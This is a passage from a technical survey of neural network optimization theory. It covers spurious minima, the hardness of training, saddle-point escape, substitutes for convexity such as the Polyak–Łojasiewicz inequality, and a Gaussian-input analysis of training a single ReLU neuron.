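| Function computed | Loss | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| $0$ | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 | saddle |
| $0.302+0.7(x-0.378)^3$, or its mirror image $-0.302+0.7(x+0.378)^3$ | 14/75 ≈ 0.187 | saddle |
| $1.4x^3$ | 8/75 ≈ 0.107 | spurious minimum or saddle |
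| $x$ | 0 | global minimum |

The function $1.4x^3$ is the multiple of $x^3$ closest to $x$ in squared error. Let $t_i=v_iw_i^3$ be the coefficient of $x^3$ that neuron $i$ contributes, so the $t_i$ add up to 1.4 when the network computes this function. Such a parameter setting is a spurious local minimum if exactly one $t_i$ is nonnegative, and a saddle if two or more are.

To see why, shift each pivot slightly, so that neuron $i$ computes $t_i(x+\delta_i)^3$. To second order in the shifts, the function gains

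$$3x^2\sum_i t_i\delta_i+3x\sum_i t_i\delta_i^2.$$

A small positive multiple of $x$ lowers the loss, because $\int x(1.4x^3-x)\,dx=-8/75$. A multiple of $x^2$ raises it. The loss therefore falls if the first sum is zero and the second is positive. If two coefficients $t_1$ and $t_2$ are positive, we can make this happen by setting $\delta_1=t_2s$ and $\delta_2=-t_1s$ for a small $s$ and leaving the other pivots unchanged. If only one coefficient is positive, it must exceed the combined size of the negative ones, since the coefficients add up to 1.4. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that the second sum cannot be positive when the first is zero. The full proof rules out every other small change.

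A neuron with $t_i=0$ counts towards the saddle case because it can start contributing. A spurious minimum with ten neurons must therefore have nine negative coefficients and one positive coefficient that outweighs them.

The global minimum exists only with at least three neurons. To compute $x$, the cubic and quadratic terms must cancel, and with two neurons this forces both coefficients to be zero or both pivots to be equal. Three neurons are enough, because

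$$(x+1)^3+(x-1)^3-2x^3=6x.$$

With one or two neurons the loss can only approach zero, for instance when a single neuron computes

$$\frac n3\Big(1+\frac xn\Big)^3-\frac n3=x+\frac{x^2}{n}+\frac{x^3}{3n^2},$$

whose loss is about $0.4/n^2$. Ibragimov and colleagues prove that along every sequence of weights whose loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit. More generally, with the activation $z^m$ a network needs at least $m$ neurons to reach zero loss on a non-constant straight line. Moderate weights are already better than the spurious minimum: $n=2$ gives a loss of about 0.102, against 0.107.

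### Hardness in the worst case

A better optimiser might avoid some bad minima, but no efficient optimiser can avoid them on every data set unless P = NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest proved that training a network of two hidden neurons and one output neuron is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and its solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Each neuron in their network outputs 0 or 1 depending on whether its input passes a threshold. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018) proves that training a ReLU network with two hidden layers is NP-hard.

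Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks*, note that it is unclear how to derive hardness for ReLU networks from the Blum–Rivest theorem, although other papers have cited the theorem for this. They prove hardness separately, for shallow networks without biases. Minimising the squared loss of a single ReLU neuron is NP-hard, and so is getting within a large factor of the minimum. For any fixed number $k\ge2$ of neurons, minimising the loss is NP-hard even if some $k$-neuron network fits every label exactly.

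Training a single ReLU neuron is an exception when some weight vector fits every label exactly. Each positive label then requires $w\cdot x_j=y_j$, and each zero label requires $w\cdot x_j\le0$. These constraints are linear, so a linear program finds a solution in polynomial time. Gradient descent can still fail on such data, as it does on the one-weight ReLU loss when it starts from a negative weight.

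Inexact labels make the problem combinatorial, because the algorithm has to choose the examples on which the neuron should output zero. Each choice leaves a convex problem. The number of choices can grow exponentially, but in a fixed dimension $d$ it grows only polynomially, because a hyperplane through the origin can split $N$ points in only about $N^{d-1}$ ways. Arora and colleagues (2018) enumerated such splits to train shallow ReLU networks exactly, in time polynomial in $N$ when both the dimension and the width are fixed.

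Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that training is NP-hard even for two-dimensional inputs if the number of neurons can grow with the problem. They also showed that, under a standard complexity assumption, any algorithm that decides whether four ReLU neurons can reach zero training error has a running time in which the power of $N$ grows with the dimension.

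Accepting a small error makes training easier, but it can still take a lot of computation. When weight vectors and inputs have length at most 1 and labels lie between $-k$ and $k$, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest average squared error in time $2^{O(k^5/\varepsilon^2)}$ times a polynomial in the dimension and the number of examples. If the labels are exact, the exponent falls to roughly $k^3/\varepsilon$. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is essentially the best possible under two further assumptions, about approximating logical satisfiability and finding dense subgraphs. Ignoring constants, $\varepsilon=0.1$ means a factor of $2^{100}$ for one neuron with arbitrary labels, and $2^{10}$ for a few neurons with exact labels.

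These theorems rule out an efficient algorithm that trains a network of a given size on every data set. Their proofs build training sets that encode difficult combinatorial problems, so they do not show that typical data are hard. Most of the theorems also require the algorithm to return a network of the given size. An algorithm that may return any function can come within $\varepsilon$ of the best single ReLU neuron in time $2^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ times a polynomial in the dimension. Under the dense-subgraph assumption, no algorithm that must return a ReLU neuron can run this fast. Enlarging the network can also help, since a network with more hidden neurons than training examples can fit arbitrary labels.

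### Hardness with Gaussian inputs

With standard Gaussian inputs, a hard problem can't be encoded in the input data, but other obstacles remain. The population loss can still have spurious minima when the student and teacher networks have equal width. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) gives a computer-assisted proof of this for 6 to 20 neurons. Training can also still be computationally hard, but the hardness now comes from the teacher.

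One family of lower bounds concerns statistical-query algorithms, which access the data only through averages over its distribution, each returned with a small error. Gradient descent on the population squared loss is of this type, because its gradient depends on the labels $y$ only through averages $\mathbb{E}[y\,g(x)]$, where $g$ is a derivative of the student network. A teacher is hard for such methods to learn if all these averages are close to zero.

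Four ReLU neurons can compute $|x_1|-|x_2|$. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees changes the sign of this function and leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, so its average product with any constant or linear function is zero. Eight neurons can compute

$$|x_1|+|x_2|-\frac{|x_1+x_2|}{\sqrt2}-\frac{|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2},$$

which changes sign under a rotation by 45 degrees. Its average product with any polynomial of degree 3 or less is zero. Continuing the pattern, $2m$ neurons with $m$ even give a teacher that is uncorrelated with all polynomials of degree below $m$.

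When this teacher lies in an unknown plane of a $d$-dimensional input space, a student neuron with a random direction overlaps with the plane by only about $1/\sqrt d$, and its correlation with the labels is about $d^{-m/2}$. Estimating an average to that accuracy takes about $d^m$ examples. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to prove a lower bound for teachers with $k$ neurons. An algorithm that uses the labels only through such averages needs either exponentially many queries or an accuracy of $d^{-\Omega(k)}$, where $\Omega(k)$ means at least a constant times $k$. Making the student wider does not get around this bound, because the bound limits the information in the gradients.

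The bound depends on output weights of both signs and on hidden weight vectors that all lie in one plane. For teachers with only positive output weights, the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm when the number of neurons grows very slowly with $d$. The bound also does not apply to algorithms that use the labels in other ways. For instance, inputs with large $|y|$ are more spread out in the hidden plane than in other directions, so principal component analysis on only those inputs can find the plane. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2020) develops this idea into an algorithm whose running time is a fixed power of $d$ multiplied by a large factor that depends on the network but not on $d$.

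Cryptographic lower bounds apply to every polynomial-time algorithm, but they need larger networks and an unproven assumption. In *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024) consider shallow ReLU teachers whose width is polynomial in $d$, with Gaussian inputs and a little Gaussian noise in the labels. They prove that these teachers are hard to learn if it is hard to approximate the shortest non-zero vector in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Some modern encryption schemes rely on the difficulty of closely related lattice problems.

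Label noise matters in this type of proof. Song, Zadik and Bruna (2021), in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons*, study a teacher that applies a rapidly oscillating cosine to one hidden direction, a function that a wide shallow network can approximate. With polynomially small noise in the labels, learning this function is as hard as certain lattice problems. With exponentially small noise, a classical algorithm for finding short lattice vectors recovers the hidden direction in polynomial time. Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, prove cryptographic hardness with exact labels, but for teachers with a second hidden layer.

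## Properties that can replace convexity

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm trains a network of a given size well on every data set. A theorem that training succeeds must therefore assume something about the data, the weights or the width. Many proofs use these assumptions to show that the loss has a property weaker than convexity, then apply a general argument about gradient descent. Some of these properties only exclude certain bad outcomes, while others also bound the number of steps.

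### Benign landscapes

A loss has a benign landscape on a set of weights if it has no spurious local minima there. The function $g(w)=(w^2-1)^2$ is not convex, but its landscape is benign because its only critical points are global minima at −1 and 1 and a local maximum at 0.

Kamber and Parhi (2026) use "benign" more strictly in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*. They call a landscape benign only if it has no spurious minima and every saddle is strict, and partially benign if just one of these conditions holds. The loss $\tfrac12(u_1u_2u_3-1)^2$ of a linear network with two hidden layers has no spurious minima but has a non-strict saddle at the origin, so it is benign in the looser sense but only partially benign by their definition.

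Even without spurious minima, gradient descent can fail by running off to infinity. Li, Ding and Sun (2018), in *On the Benefit of Width for Neural Networks*, give the example

$$g(w)=\min\big(1+e^{w},\,(1-w)^2\big).$$

The function's only local minimum is the global one at $w=1$, where its value is 0. To the left of a hump near $w=-0.3$, it decreases towards 1 as $w \to -\infty$. Gradient flow from $w=-1$ reaches about $w=-6.9$ after 1,000 units of time, and the loss never falls below 1.

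Linear networks have such paths too. *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks* (Liang, Sun and Srikant, 2019) gives the example $(xyz-1)^2$, whose local minima are all global. Along the points $(x,y,z)=(-1/k,\sqrt k,1/k)$, the loss decreases towards 1 as $k$ grows, while $y$ diverges. Gradient flow does not follow this path, because it keeps $x^2-y^2$ and $x^2-z^2$ constant. If one weight diverged, all three would, and the loss would grow without bound.

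A coercive loss tends to infinity whenever the weights do, so it has no decreasing paths to infinity. Adding a penalty on large weights makes a loss coercive but may also create spurious minima. Liang and colleagues avoid this problem for shallow classification networks with the activation $\max(0,z)^2$ and more neurons than training examples. For almost every choice of sufficiently small cubic penalties, the network classifies all the training examples correctly at every local minimum.

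### Spurious valleys

A spurious valley is a connected region of weights with loss at or below some level that contains no global minimum. In the example by Li and colleagues, the points with loss at most 1.5 form two separate pieces, roughly $w\le-0.69$ and $-0.22\le w\le 2.22$. The left piece is a spurious valley, although it contains no local minimum.

*Spurious Valleys in Two-layer Neural Network Optimization Landscapes* (Venturi, Bandeira and Bruna, 2018) gives an equivalent condition: a loss has no spurious valleys if, from every point, some continuous path leads to a global minimum without the loss rising.

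The path may be flat for part of the way, and gradient descent can't follow a flat path. For the one-weight ReLU loss $\tfrac12(\max(0,w)-1)^2$, moving right from any negative weight keeps the loss at ½ until $w=0$ and then lowers it to zero at $w=1$. The loss therefore has no spurious valleys, yet every negative weight is a spurious local minimum. A benign landscape can also have a spurious valley, so neither property implies the other. Having no spurious valleys does rule out strict spurious minima, which are lower than every other point nearby.

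Flat minima can trap gradient flow even when it starts where the gradient is not zero. Li and colleagues use the function $(1-uv^2)^2$, which has a spurious local minimum at $(-1,0)$ because $uv^2\le0$ at all nearby points, so the loss there is at least 1. A path from $(-1,0)$ along $v=0$ to $(1,0)$, and then straight to $(1,1)$, reaches a global minimum without increasing the loss. Gradient flow, however, keeps $u^2-v^2/2$ constant. If it starts with $u<0$ and $u^2>v^2/2$, then $u$ never reaches zero and the loss never falls below 1. From $(-1,0.1)$, it converges to about $(-0.9975,0)$.

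### Avoiding strict saddles

Strict saddles are less of an obstacle than spurious minima, because gradient descent from a random start almost never converges to one. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, prove this under four assumptions:

- the function has continuous second derivatives;
- its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved;
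- the step size is constant and below $1/L$;
- the starting point has a probability density, so that any set of zero volume has probability zero.

Under these conditions, the probability of converging to any given strict saddle is zero.

For a quadratic function with its saddle at the origin, each gradient descent step of size $\alpha$ multiplies the coordinate along a direction with curvature $\lambda$ by $1-\alpha\lambda$. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the coordinate shrinks when $\lambda$ is positive and grows when $\lambda$ is negative. Gradient descent therefore converges to the saddle only if the starting point has a coordinate of exactly zero in every direction of negative curvature, and such points have zero volume.

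Near a strict saddle of a general function, the stable manifold theorem gives a curved surface of zero volume in place of this flat set. Any run that converges to the saddle must eventually stay on the surface, so for some $k$ its starting point is in the set of points that reach the surface after $k$ steps. With $\alpha<1/L$ a gradient step is smoothly invertible, so each of these sets has zero volume, and so does their countable union.

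Gradient descent from a random starting point avoids any countable set of strict saddles with probability one. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends this result to continuous families of saddles, which matter for neural networks because rescaling a ReLU neuron turns one critical point into a curve of them. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems* (2020) proves that stochastic gradient descent, which uses noisy estimates of the gradient, also avoids strict saddles with probability one.

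The limit on the step size is mostly unnecessary. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (Musat and Boumal, 2025) proves that for any function with continuous second derivatives, gradient descent avoids strict saddles for almost every constant step size, however large. The paper also gives exceptions, including a function that equals $(x_1^2-x_2^2)/2$ near the origin and $(x_1^2+x_2^2)/2$ at distances greater than 2. With a step size of exactly 1, gradient descent jumps from every point in the outer region to the saddle at the origin in one step.

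The theorem does not extend to non-strict saddles. On $w^3$ with step size 1/3, gradient descent replaces $w$ by $w-w^2$, so every starting point between 0 and 1 converges to 0, even though the function is unbounded below.

If every local minimum of a function is global and every other critical point is a strict saddle (which here includes local maxima with downward curvature), then gradient descent reaches a global minimum with probability one, provided it converges. Convergence needs a separate proof. Lee and colleagues show that gradient descent converges if the critical points are isolated and the points below any given loss form a bounded set.

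The creases in a ReLU network's empirical loss violate the smoothness assumption, but the population loss is smoother. For standard Gaussian inputs and output weights fixed at 1, *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (Safran, Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) proves that the population loss has continuous second derivatives wherever no hidden weight vector is zero.

### How long an escape can take

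A method that avoids saddles in the limit can still spend a very long time near them. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) states a quantitative version of the strict saddle property, in which every point has a large gradient, a direction of clearly negative curvature, or a local minimum close by. It notes that even with this property, convergence with probability one may still be slow.

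Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, construct a function of $d$ variables whose size and smoothness constants grow only polynomially with $d$. Gradient descent started at a uniformly random point in the cube $[-1,1]^d$, with a step size of at most $1/L$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient, nevertheless stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in $d$.

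Gradient descent passes close to $d$ saddles in turn on its way to a minimum. While it leaves one saddle, the coordinate along which it will leave the next one shrinks. For example, on $x_1^2-x_2^2$ with step size ¼, each step halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. A coordinate that halves for $t$ steps and then grows by half per step takes about $1.7t$ steps to return to its original size. If leaving each saddle takes 1.7 times as long as leaving the one before, the time increases by a factor of about 40,000 over twenty saddles.

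Adding a small random vector to the weights when the gradient becomes small prevents this slowdown, because it restores the shrunken coordinate to a reasonable size. Du and colleagues prove that this method, called perturbed gradient descent, gets close to a local minimum of the same function in polynomially many steps. The slowdown can occur even in two dimensions. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) gives a function of two variables on which plain gradient descent can take exponentially long to escape a saddle point.

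Non-strict saddles can be worse. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues study tree tensor networks, which generalize linear networks by letting each node multiply several inputs, in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026). They prove that for every target such a network can represent, all local minima that satisfy a minimum-norm condition are global, and the loss has no bad valleys. Yet these networks can represent parity functions, which output whether the number of ones in some subset of $n$ input bits is odd. Gradient descent on the population loss cannot learn an unknown parity in polynomially many steps if its gradients have a small error, as in the statistical-query model.

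Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddles could explain the difficulty. For parity of $n$ bits they find a saddle of order at least $n/2$, meaning that moving a small distance $v$ from it lowers the loss by at most a constant times $v^{n/2}$. With 20 bits the order is at least 10. Gradient flow takes about 1.25 million units of time to move from $v=0.1$ to $v=1$ if the loss falls as $-v^{10}$, compared with 1.15 units if it falls as $-v^2$.

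### One-point convexity

Properties that bound the number of steps usually relate the gradient to the remaining distance or the remaining loss. A function $g$ is one-point convex towards a target $u_*$ if

$$\nabla g(u)\cdot(u-u_*)>0$$

for every other $u$ in some region. The negative gradient then always has a positive component towards the target, so gradient flow always moves closer to it. A convex function with a unique minimum has this property, since the tangent inequality makes the left side at least $g(u)-g(u_*)$.

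This is not enough for a rate. The function $w^4$ is one-point convex towards 0, but gradient flow needs 125,000 units of time to get from 1 to 0.001, compared with 3.5 units for $w^2$. In several dimensions the gradient can also become almost perpendicular to the direction of the target, as Safran and colleagues point out. Theorems therefore generally use one-point strong convexity, which Li and Yuan (2017), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-layer Neural Networks with ReLU Activation*, establish for part of the training of a ReLU network. It requires that for some $\delta>0$

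$$\nabla g(u)\cdot(u-u_*)\ge\delta\|u-u_*\|^2.$$

Suppose also that the gradient satisfies $\|\nabla g(u)\|\le L\|u-u_*\|$. Expanding the square after one step of gradient descent gives

$$\begin{aligned}\|u_{s+1}-u_*\|^2&=\|u_s-u_*\|^2-2\alpha\,\nabla g(u_s)\cdot(u_s-u_*)+\alpha^2\|\nabla g(u_s)\|^2\\&\le(1-2\alpha\delta+\alpha^2L^2)\,\|u_s-u_*\|^2.\end{aligned}$$

The step size $\alpha=\delta/L^2$ minimises the factor on the right, which becomes $1-\delta^2/L^2$. The squared distance therefore shrinks by at least a constant factor at every step, which is called linear convergence. If $L=10\delta$, the factor is 0.99, and about 1,375 steps reduce the squared distance by a factor of a million.

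Because the distance to $u_*$ never increases, the two inequalities need to hold only in a ball around $u_*$ that contains the starting point. Gradient descent might leave a region of another shape, so a proof has to rule this out separately. Noise weakens the guarantee. For stochastic gradient descent that stays in the region, Li and Yuan bound the expected squared distance to $u_*$ after $T$ steps by a constant times $(\log T)/T$, using a step size chosen for that $T$.

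The function $(w^2-1)^2$ is not one-point convex on the whole line. At $w=-\tfrac12$ its negative gradient points towards −1 and away from 1, and at $w=\tfrac12$ it points towards 1 and away from −1. But for $w\ge\tfrac12$ the function is one-point strongly convex towards 1 with $\delta=3$. Reordering a network's neurons usually produces several global minima, so one-point convexity of its loss can likewise hold only in a region around one of them.

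### The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality involves no target point. It requires that for some $\mu>0$

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla g(u)\|^2\ge\mu\,\big(g(u)-g_*\big),$$

where $g_*$ is the minimum value of $g$. Any point with zero gradient must then have the minimum value, so every critical point is a global minimum. There can be many of them.

Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, give a short proof that gradient descent converges linearly. If the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved, then

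$$g(v)\le g(u)+\nabla g(u)\cdot(v-u)+\tfrac L2\|v-u\|^2.$$

Taking $v$ to be the result of a gradient step of size $1/L$ from $u=u_s$ gives

$$g(u_{s+1})\le g(u_s)-\frac1{2L}\|\nabla g(u_s)\|^2\le g(u_s)-\frac\mu L\big(g(u_s)-g_*\big).$$

Subtracting $g_*$ from both sides shows that each step multiplies the gap to the minimum by at most $1-\mu/L$.

Karimi and colleagues illustrate this with $w^2+3\sin^2w$. Its second derivative, $2+6\cos 2w$, is −4 at $w=\pi/2$, so the function is not convex. Its slope is zero only at $w=0$, and the inequality holds with $\mu=1/32$. Since $L=8$, the theorem guarantees that each step multiplies the gap by at most 255/256, so about 3,500 steps are enough to reduce it a millionfold. Gradient descent can be much faster than this bound. With step size 1/8, it gets from $w=3$ to within 0.000003 of the minimum in nine steps.

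One-point strong convexity implies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality if the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. The gradient then has length at least $\delta\|u-u_*\|$, while the gap is at most $\tfrac L2\|u-u_*\|^2$, so the inequality holds with $\mu=\delta^2/L$. The converse fails because the inequality allows a whole curve of minima. For a linear neuron with loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$, the squared gradient norm is $2(a^2+w^2)$ times the loss, so

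$$\tfrac12\|\nabla L\|^2=(a^2+w^2)\,L(a,w).$$

The inequality holds with constant $\mu$ wherever $a^2+w^2\ge\mu$, even though the global minima form the curve $aw=1$. It fails at the saddle at the origin. Gradient flow keeps $c=a^2-w^2$ constant, so $a^2+w^2$ never falls below $|c|$. Unless $a$ and $w$ start with equal magnitude, the loss decreases at least as fast as $e^{-2|c|\tau}$.

Karimi and colleagues note that typical deep networks have critical points that are not global minima, so their losses cannot satisfy the Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality everywhere. A proof can still use the inequality if it holds on a region that training never leaves. Under gradient flow, the inequality limits the total distance travelled to at most $\sqrt{2(g(u_0)-g_*)/\mu}$, so a ball of this radius around the starting point $u_0$ is large enough.

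A weaker inequality gives a slower rate. Lee and colleagues consider $\|\nabla g\|\ge m\,(g-g_*)^a$ near a minimum with value $g_*$. If $a=\tfrac12$, this is the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and convergence is linear. If $a$ lies between $\tfrac12$ and 1, the distance to the minimum after $s$ steps is at most a constant times $s^{-(1-a)/(2a-1)}$. For example, the gradient of $g(w)=w^4$ has size $4g^{3/4}$, so $a=\tfrac34$ and the distance shrinks like $1/\sqrt s$.

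### Strong convexity near a minimum

A function is strongly convex in a neighbourhood if every eigenvalue of its Hessian there is at least some $\lambda>0$. Around a minimum this implies one-point strong convexity with $\delta=\lambda$, so gradient descent converges linearly from any start in a small enough ball. For smooth functions it is enough that the Hessian has only positive eigenvalues at the minimum, because the eigenvalues vary continuously.

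Strong convexity near a minimum does not imply that the minimum is global. For example, $(u^2-1)^2+0.3u$ is also strongly convex near its spurious minimum. The region of strong convexity can also be much smaller than the region from which gradient descent succeeds. The function $w^2+3\sin^2w$ is convex around its minimum only for $|w|$ up to about $0.96$, while the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality holds on the whole line.

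For equal-width ReLU networks with Gaussian inputs, orthonormal teacher weights and output weights fixed at 1, Safran and colleagues prove that the loss is strongly convex around every global minimum. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at each minimum is at least $\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.091$ for the loss without the factor ½. They do not bound the size of the neighbourhood where the loss is strongly convex.

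This kind of result can hold for a finite training set as well as for unlimited data. *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (2018) shows that the empirical loss is strongly convex in a ball around the teacher's weights and has exactly one critical point there, close to those weights. Gradient descent started in the ball converges linearly to that point.

A student network with more neurons than its teacher can split one neuron into two that share its output in any proportion. Isolated minima then become connected sets of constant loss, so strong convexity is impossible. Safran and colleagues prove that in this case the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality also fails near every global minimum at which no student neuron is zero.

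| Property | What it implies for gradient descent | Rate | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign landscape | if it converges to a local minimum, that minimum is global | none | whole space or a stated set |
| All saddles strict | almost no start leads to convergence to a saddle | none; escape can take exponentially long | whole space |
| No spurious valleys | a path to a global minimum exists along which the loss never rises, but training may not follow it | none | whole space |
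| One-point convexity | gradient flow always moves closer to the target | none | usually a region around the target |
| One-point strong convexity with a gradient bound | it converges to the target | linear | usually a ball around the target |
| Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with a smooth gradient | the loss converges to its global minimum | linear | whole space, or a region that training does not leave |
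| Strong convexity near a minimum | it converges to that minimum, which may be spurious | linear | local |

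## Gaussian inputs and the single neuron

A proof that uses a property in place of convexity has to show that the particular loss has that property. This is much easier with standard Gaussian inputs, because the population loss of a ReLU network is then an explicit formula in the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. For a single neuron, the formula describes the whole course of training.

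### The Gaussian ReLU formula

A standard Gaussian input has $d$ independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\|x\|^2/2}$, which depends only on the length of $x$, so rotating the inputs does not change their distribution. Rotating all the student's and teacher's weight vectors together therefore leaves the population loss unchanged. The loss depends only on the lengths of these vectors and the angles between them, so if those are fixed, it is the same for any $d$.

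Write $k(w,v)=\mathbb{E}[\sigma(w\cdot x)\,\sigma(v\cdot x)]$ for the average product of two ReLU neurons. If all output weights are 1, expanding the square in the loss gives

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}k(w_i,w_j)-\sum_{i,j}k(w_i,v_j)+\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}k(v_i,v_j),$$

so a formula for $k$ is a formula for the loss.

Only the part of $x$ in the plane of $w$ and $v$ affects $k$. Give this part polar coordinates, with radius $\rho$ and angle $\varphi$ from $w$, and let $v$ lie at angle $\theta$. Then $w\cdot x=\|w\|\rho\cos\varphi$ and $v\cdot x=\|v\|\rho\cos(\varphi-\theta)$. Both are positive exactly when $\varphi$ lies between $\theta-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$. The angle $\varphi$ is uniform and independent of $\rho$, and $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2]=2$, so

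$$k(w,v)=\frac{\|w\|\|v\|}{\pi}\int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\varphi\,\cos(\varphi-\theta)\,d\varphi.$$

The integrand equals $\tfrac12\cos\theta+\tfrac12\cos(2\varphi-\theta)$, and integrating it gives

$$k(w,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\|w\|\|v\|\big(\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big).$$

For unit vectors, the formula gives ½ when they coincide, $1/(2\pi)$ when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, trace the formula to a 2009 paper by Cho and Saul.

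The gradient with respect to $w$ has two parts. Lengthening $w$ changes $k$ at the rate $k/\|w\|$. Turning $w$ towards $v$ reduces $\theta$, and the bracket in the formula has derivative $-(\pi-\theta)\sin\theta$. Adding the two parts gives

$$\nabla_w k(w,v)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\|v\|\sin\theta\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}+(\pi-\theta)\,v\Big).$$

Safran and Shamir used these expressions, together with the second derivatives, for their computer-assisted proof that spurious minima exist.

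The formula also gives the exact loss halfway between two copies of the teacher $\max(0,x_1)+\max(0,x_2)$. At that midpoint the student computes $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$, which is a single neuron with weight vector $u=(1,1)$ of length $\sqrt2$. Its average square is $k(u,u)=1$. It makes an angle of 45 degrees with each teacher neuron, so its average product with each is $\tfrac38+\tfrac1{2\pi}$. The teacher's average square is $1+\tfrac1\pi$. The loss is therefore

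$$\tfrac12\Big(1-2\cdot2\big(\tfrac38+\tfrac1{2\pi}\big)+1+\tfrac1\pi\Big)=\tfrac14-\tfrac1{2\pi}\approx0.091.$$

### One ReLU neuron without a bias

Let one student neuron learn from one teacher neuron, both with output weight 1. Take $\|v\|=1$, and write $r$ for the length of $w$ and $g(\theta)=\sin\theta+(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta$. The loss and its gradient are

$$L=\tfrac14r^2+\tfrac14-\frac{r\,g(\theta)}{2\pi},\qquad \nabla L=\tfrac12w-\frac{1}{2\pi}\Big(\sin\theta\,\frac{w}{r}+(\pi-\theta)v\Big).$$

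As $\theta$ goes from 0 to $\pi$, $g$ decreases from $\pi$ to 0.

At a critical point with $w\ne0$, the part of the gradient perpendicular to $w$ must be zero. Its size is $(\pi-\theta)\sin\theta/(2\pi)$, so $\theta$ must be 0 or $\pi$. If $\theta=0$, the gradient is $\tfrac12(w-v)$, which is zero only at $w=v$. If $\theta=\pi$, the gradient is $\tfrac12w$, which is not zero. So the teacher's weight vector $v$ is the only critical point, except possibly the origin.

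The loss has a sharp point at the origin, where its value is ¼. Moving a small distance $r$ away at angle $\theta$ changes the loss by about $-r\,g(\theta)/(2\pi)$. The loss decreases in every direction except the one exactly opposite to $v$, so the origin is not a local minimum. Gradient descent from the origin depends on the slope the software assigns to the ReLU at zero. If the slope is 0, the gradient is zero and the weights never move. If it is 1, the gradient is $-\tfrac12v$, and a single step of size 2 reaches the teacher $v$ exactly. Yehudai and Shamir (2020) note in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* that some earlier convergence proofs relied on starting exactly at the origin with a positive slope. Those proofs do not extend to nearby starting points, because the gradient changes abruptly with direction close to the origin.

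On the ray opposite to $v$ the loss is $\tfrac14r^2+\tfrac14$. Gradient flow started on this ray shrinks $w$ towards the origin like $e^{-\tau/2}$ without changing its direction. A random initialization lies on this ray with probability zero.

From every other non-zero start, gradient flow converges to the teacher. In terms of the angle and the length, the flow is

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\tau}=-\frac{(\pi-\theta)\sin\theta}{2\pi r},\qquad \frac{dr}{d\tau}=\tfrac12\Big(\frac{g(\theta)}{\pi}-r\Big).$$

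The angle never increases. The length $r$ always moves towards $g(\theta)/\pi$, which grows as the angle falls. If the starting values are $r_0$ and $\theta_0$, then $r$ never drops below the smaller of $r_0$ and $g(\theta_0)/\pi$, so the weight vector stays away from the origin. The length also never exceeds $M=\max(r_0,1)$. Dividing the first equation by $\sin\theta$ then shows that $\tan(\theta/2)$ shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-c\tau}$ with $c=(\pi-\theta_0)/(2\pi M)$. Once the angle is near zero, $r$ approaches 1. A student that starts perpendicular to the teacher with length at most 1 has $c=\tfrac14$.

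Starting close to the opposite ray adds surprisingly little time. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and is 0.01 radians from the ray. At first it barely turns, and it shrinks to a length of about 0.003 in 11 units of time. A short vector turns quickly because $r$ is in the denominator of the first equation, so $w$ then turns towards the teacher in less than one more unit. The delay grows only logarithmically as the starting angle from the ray shrinks.

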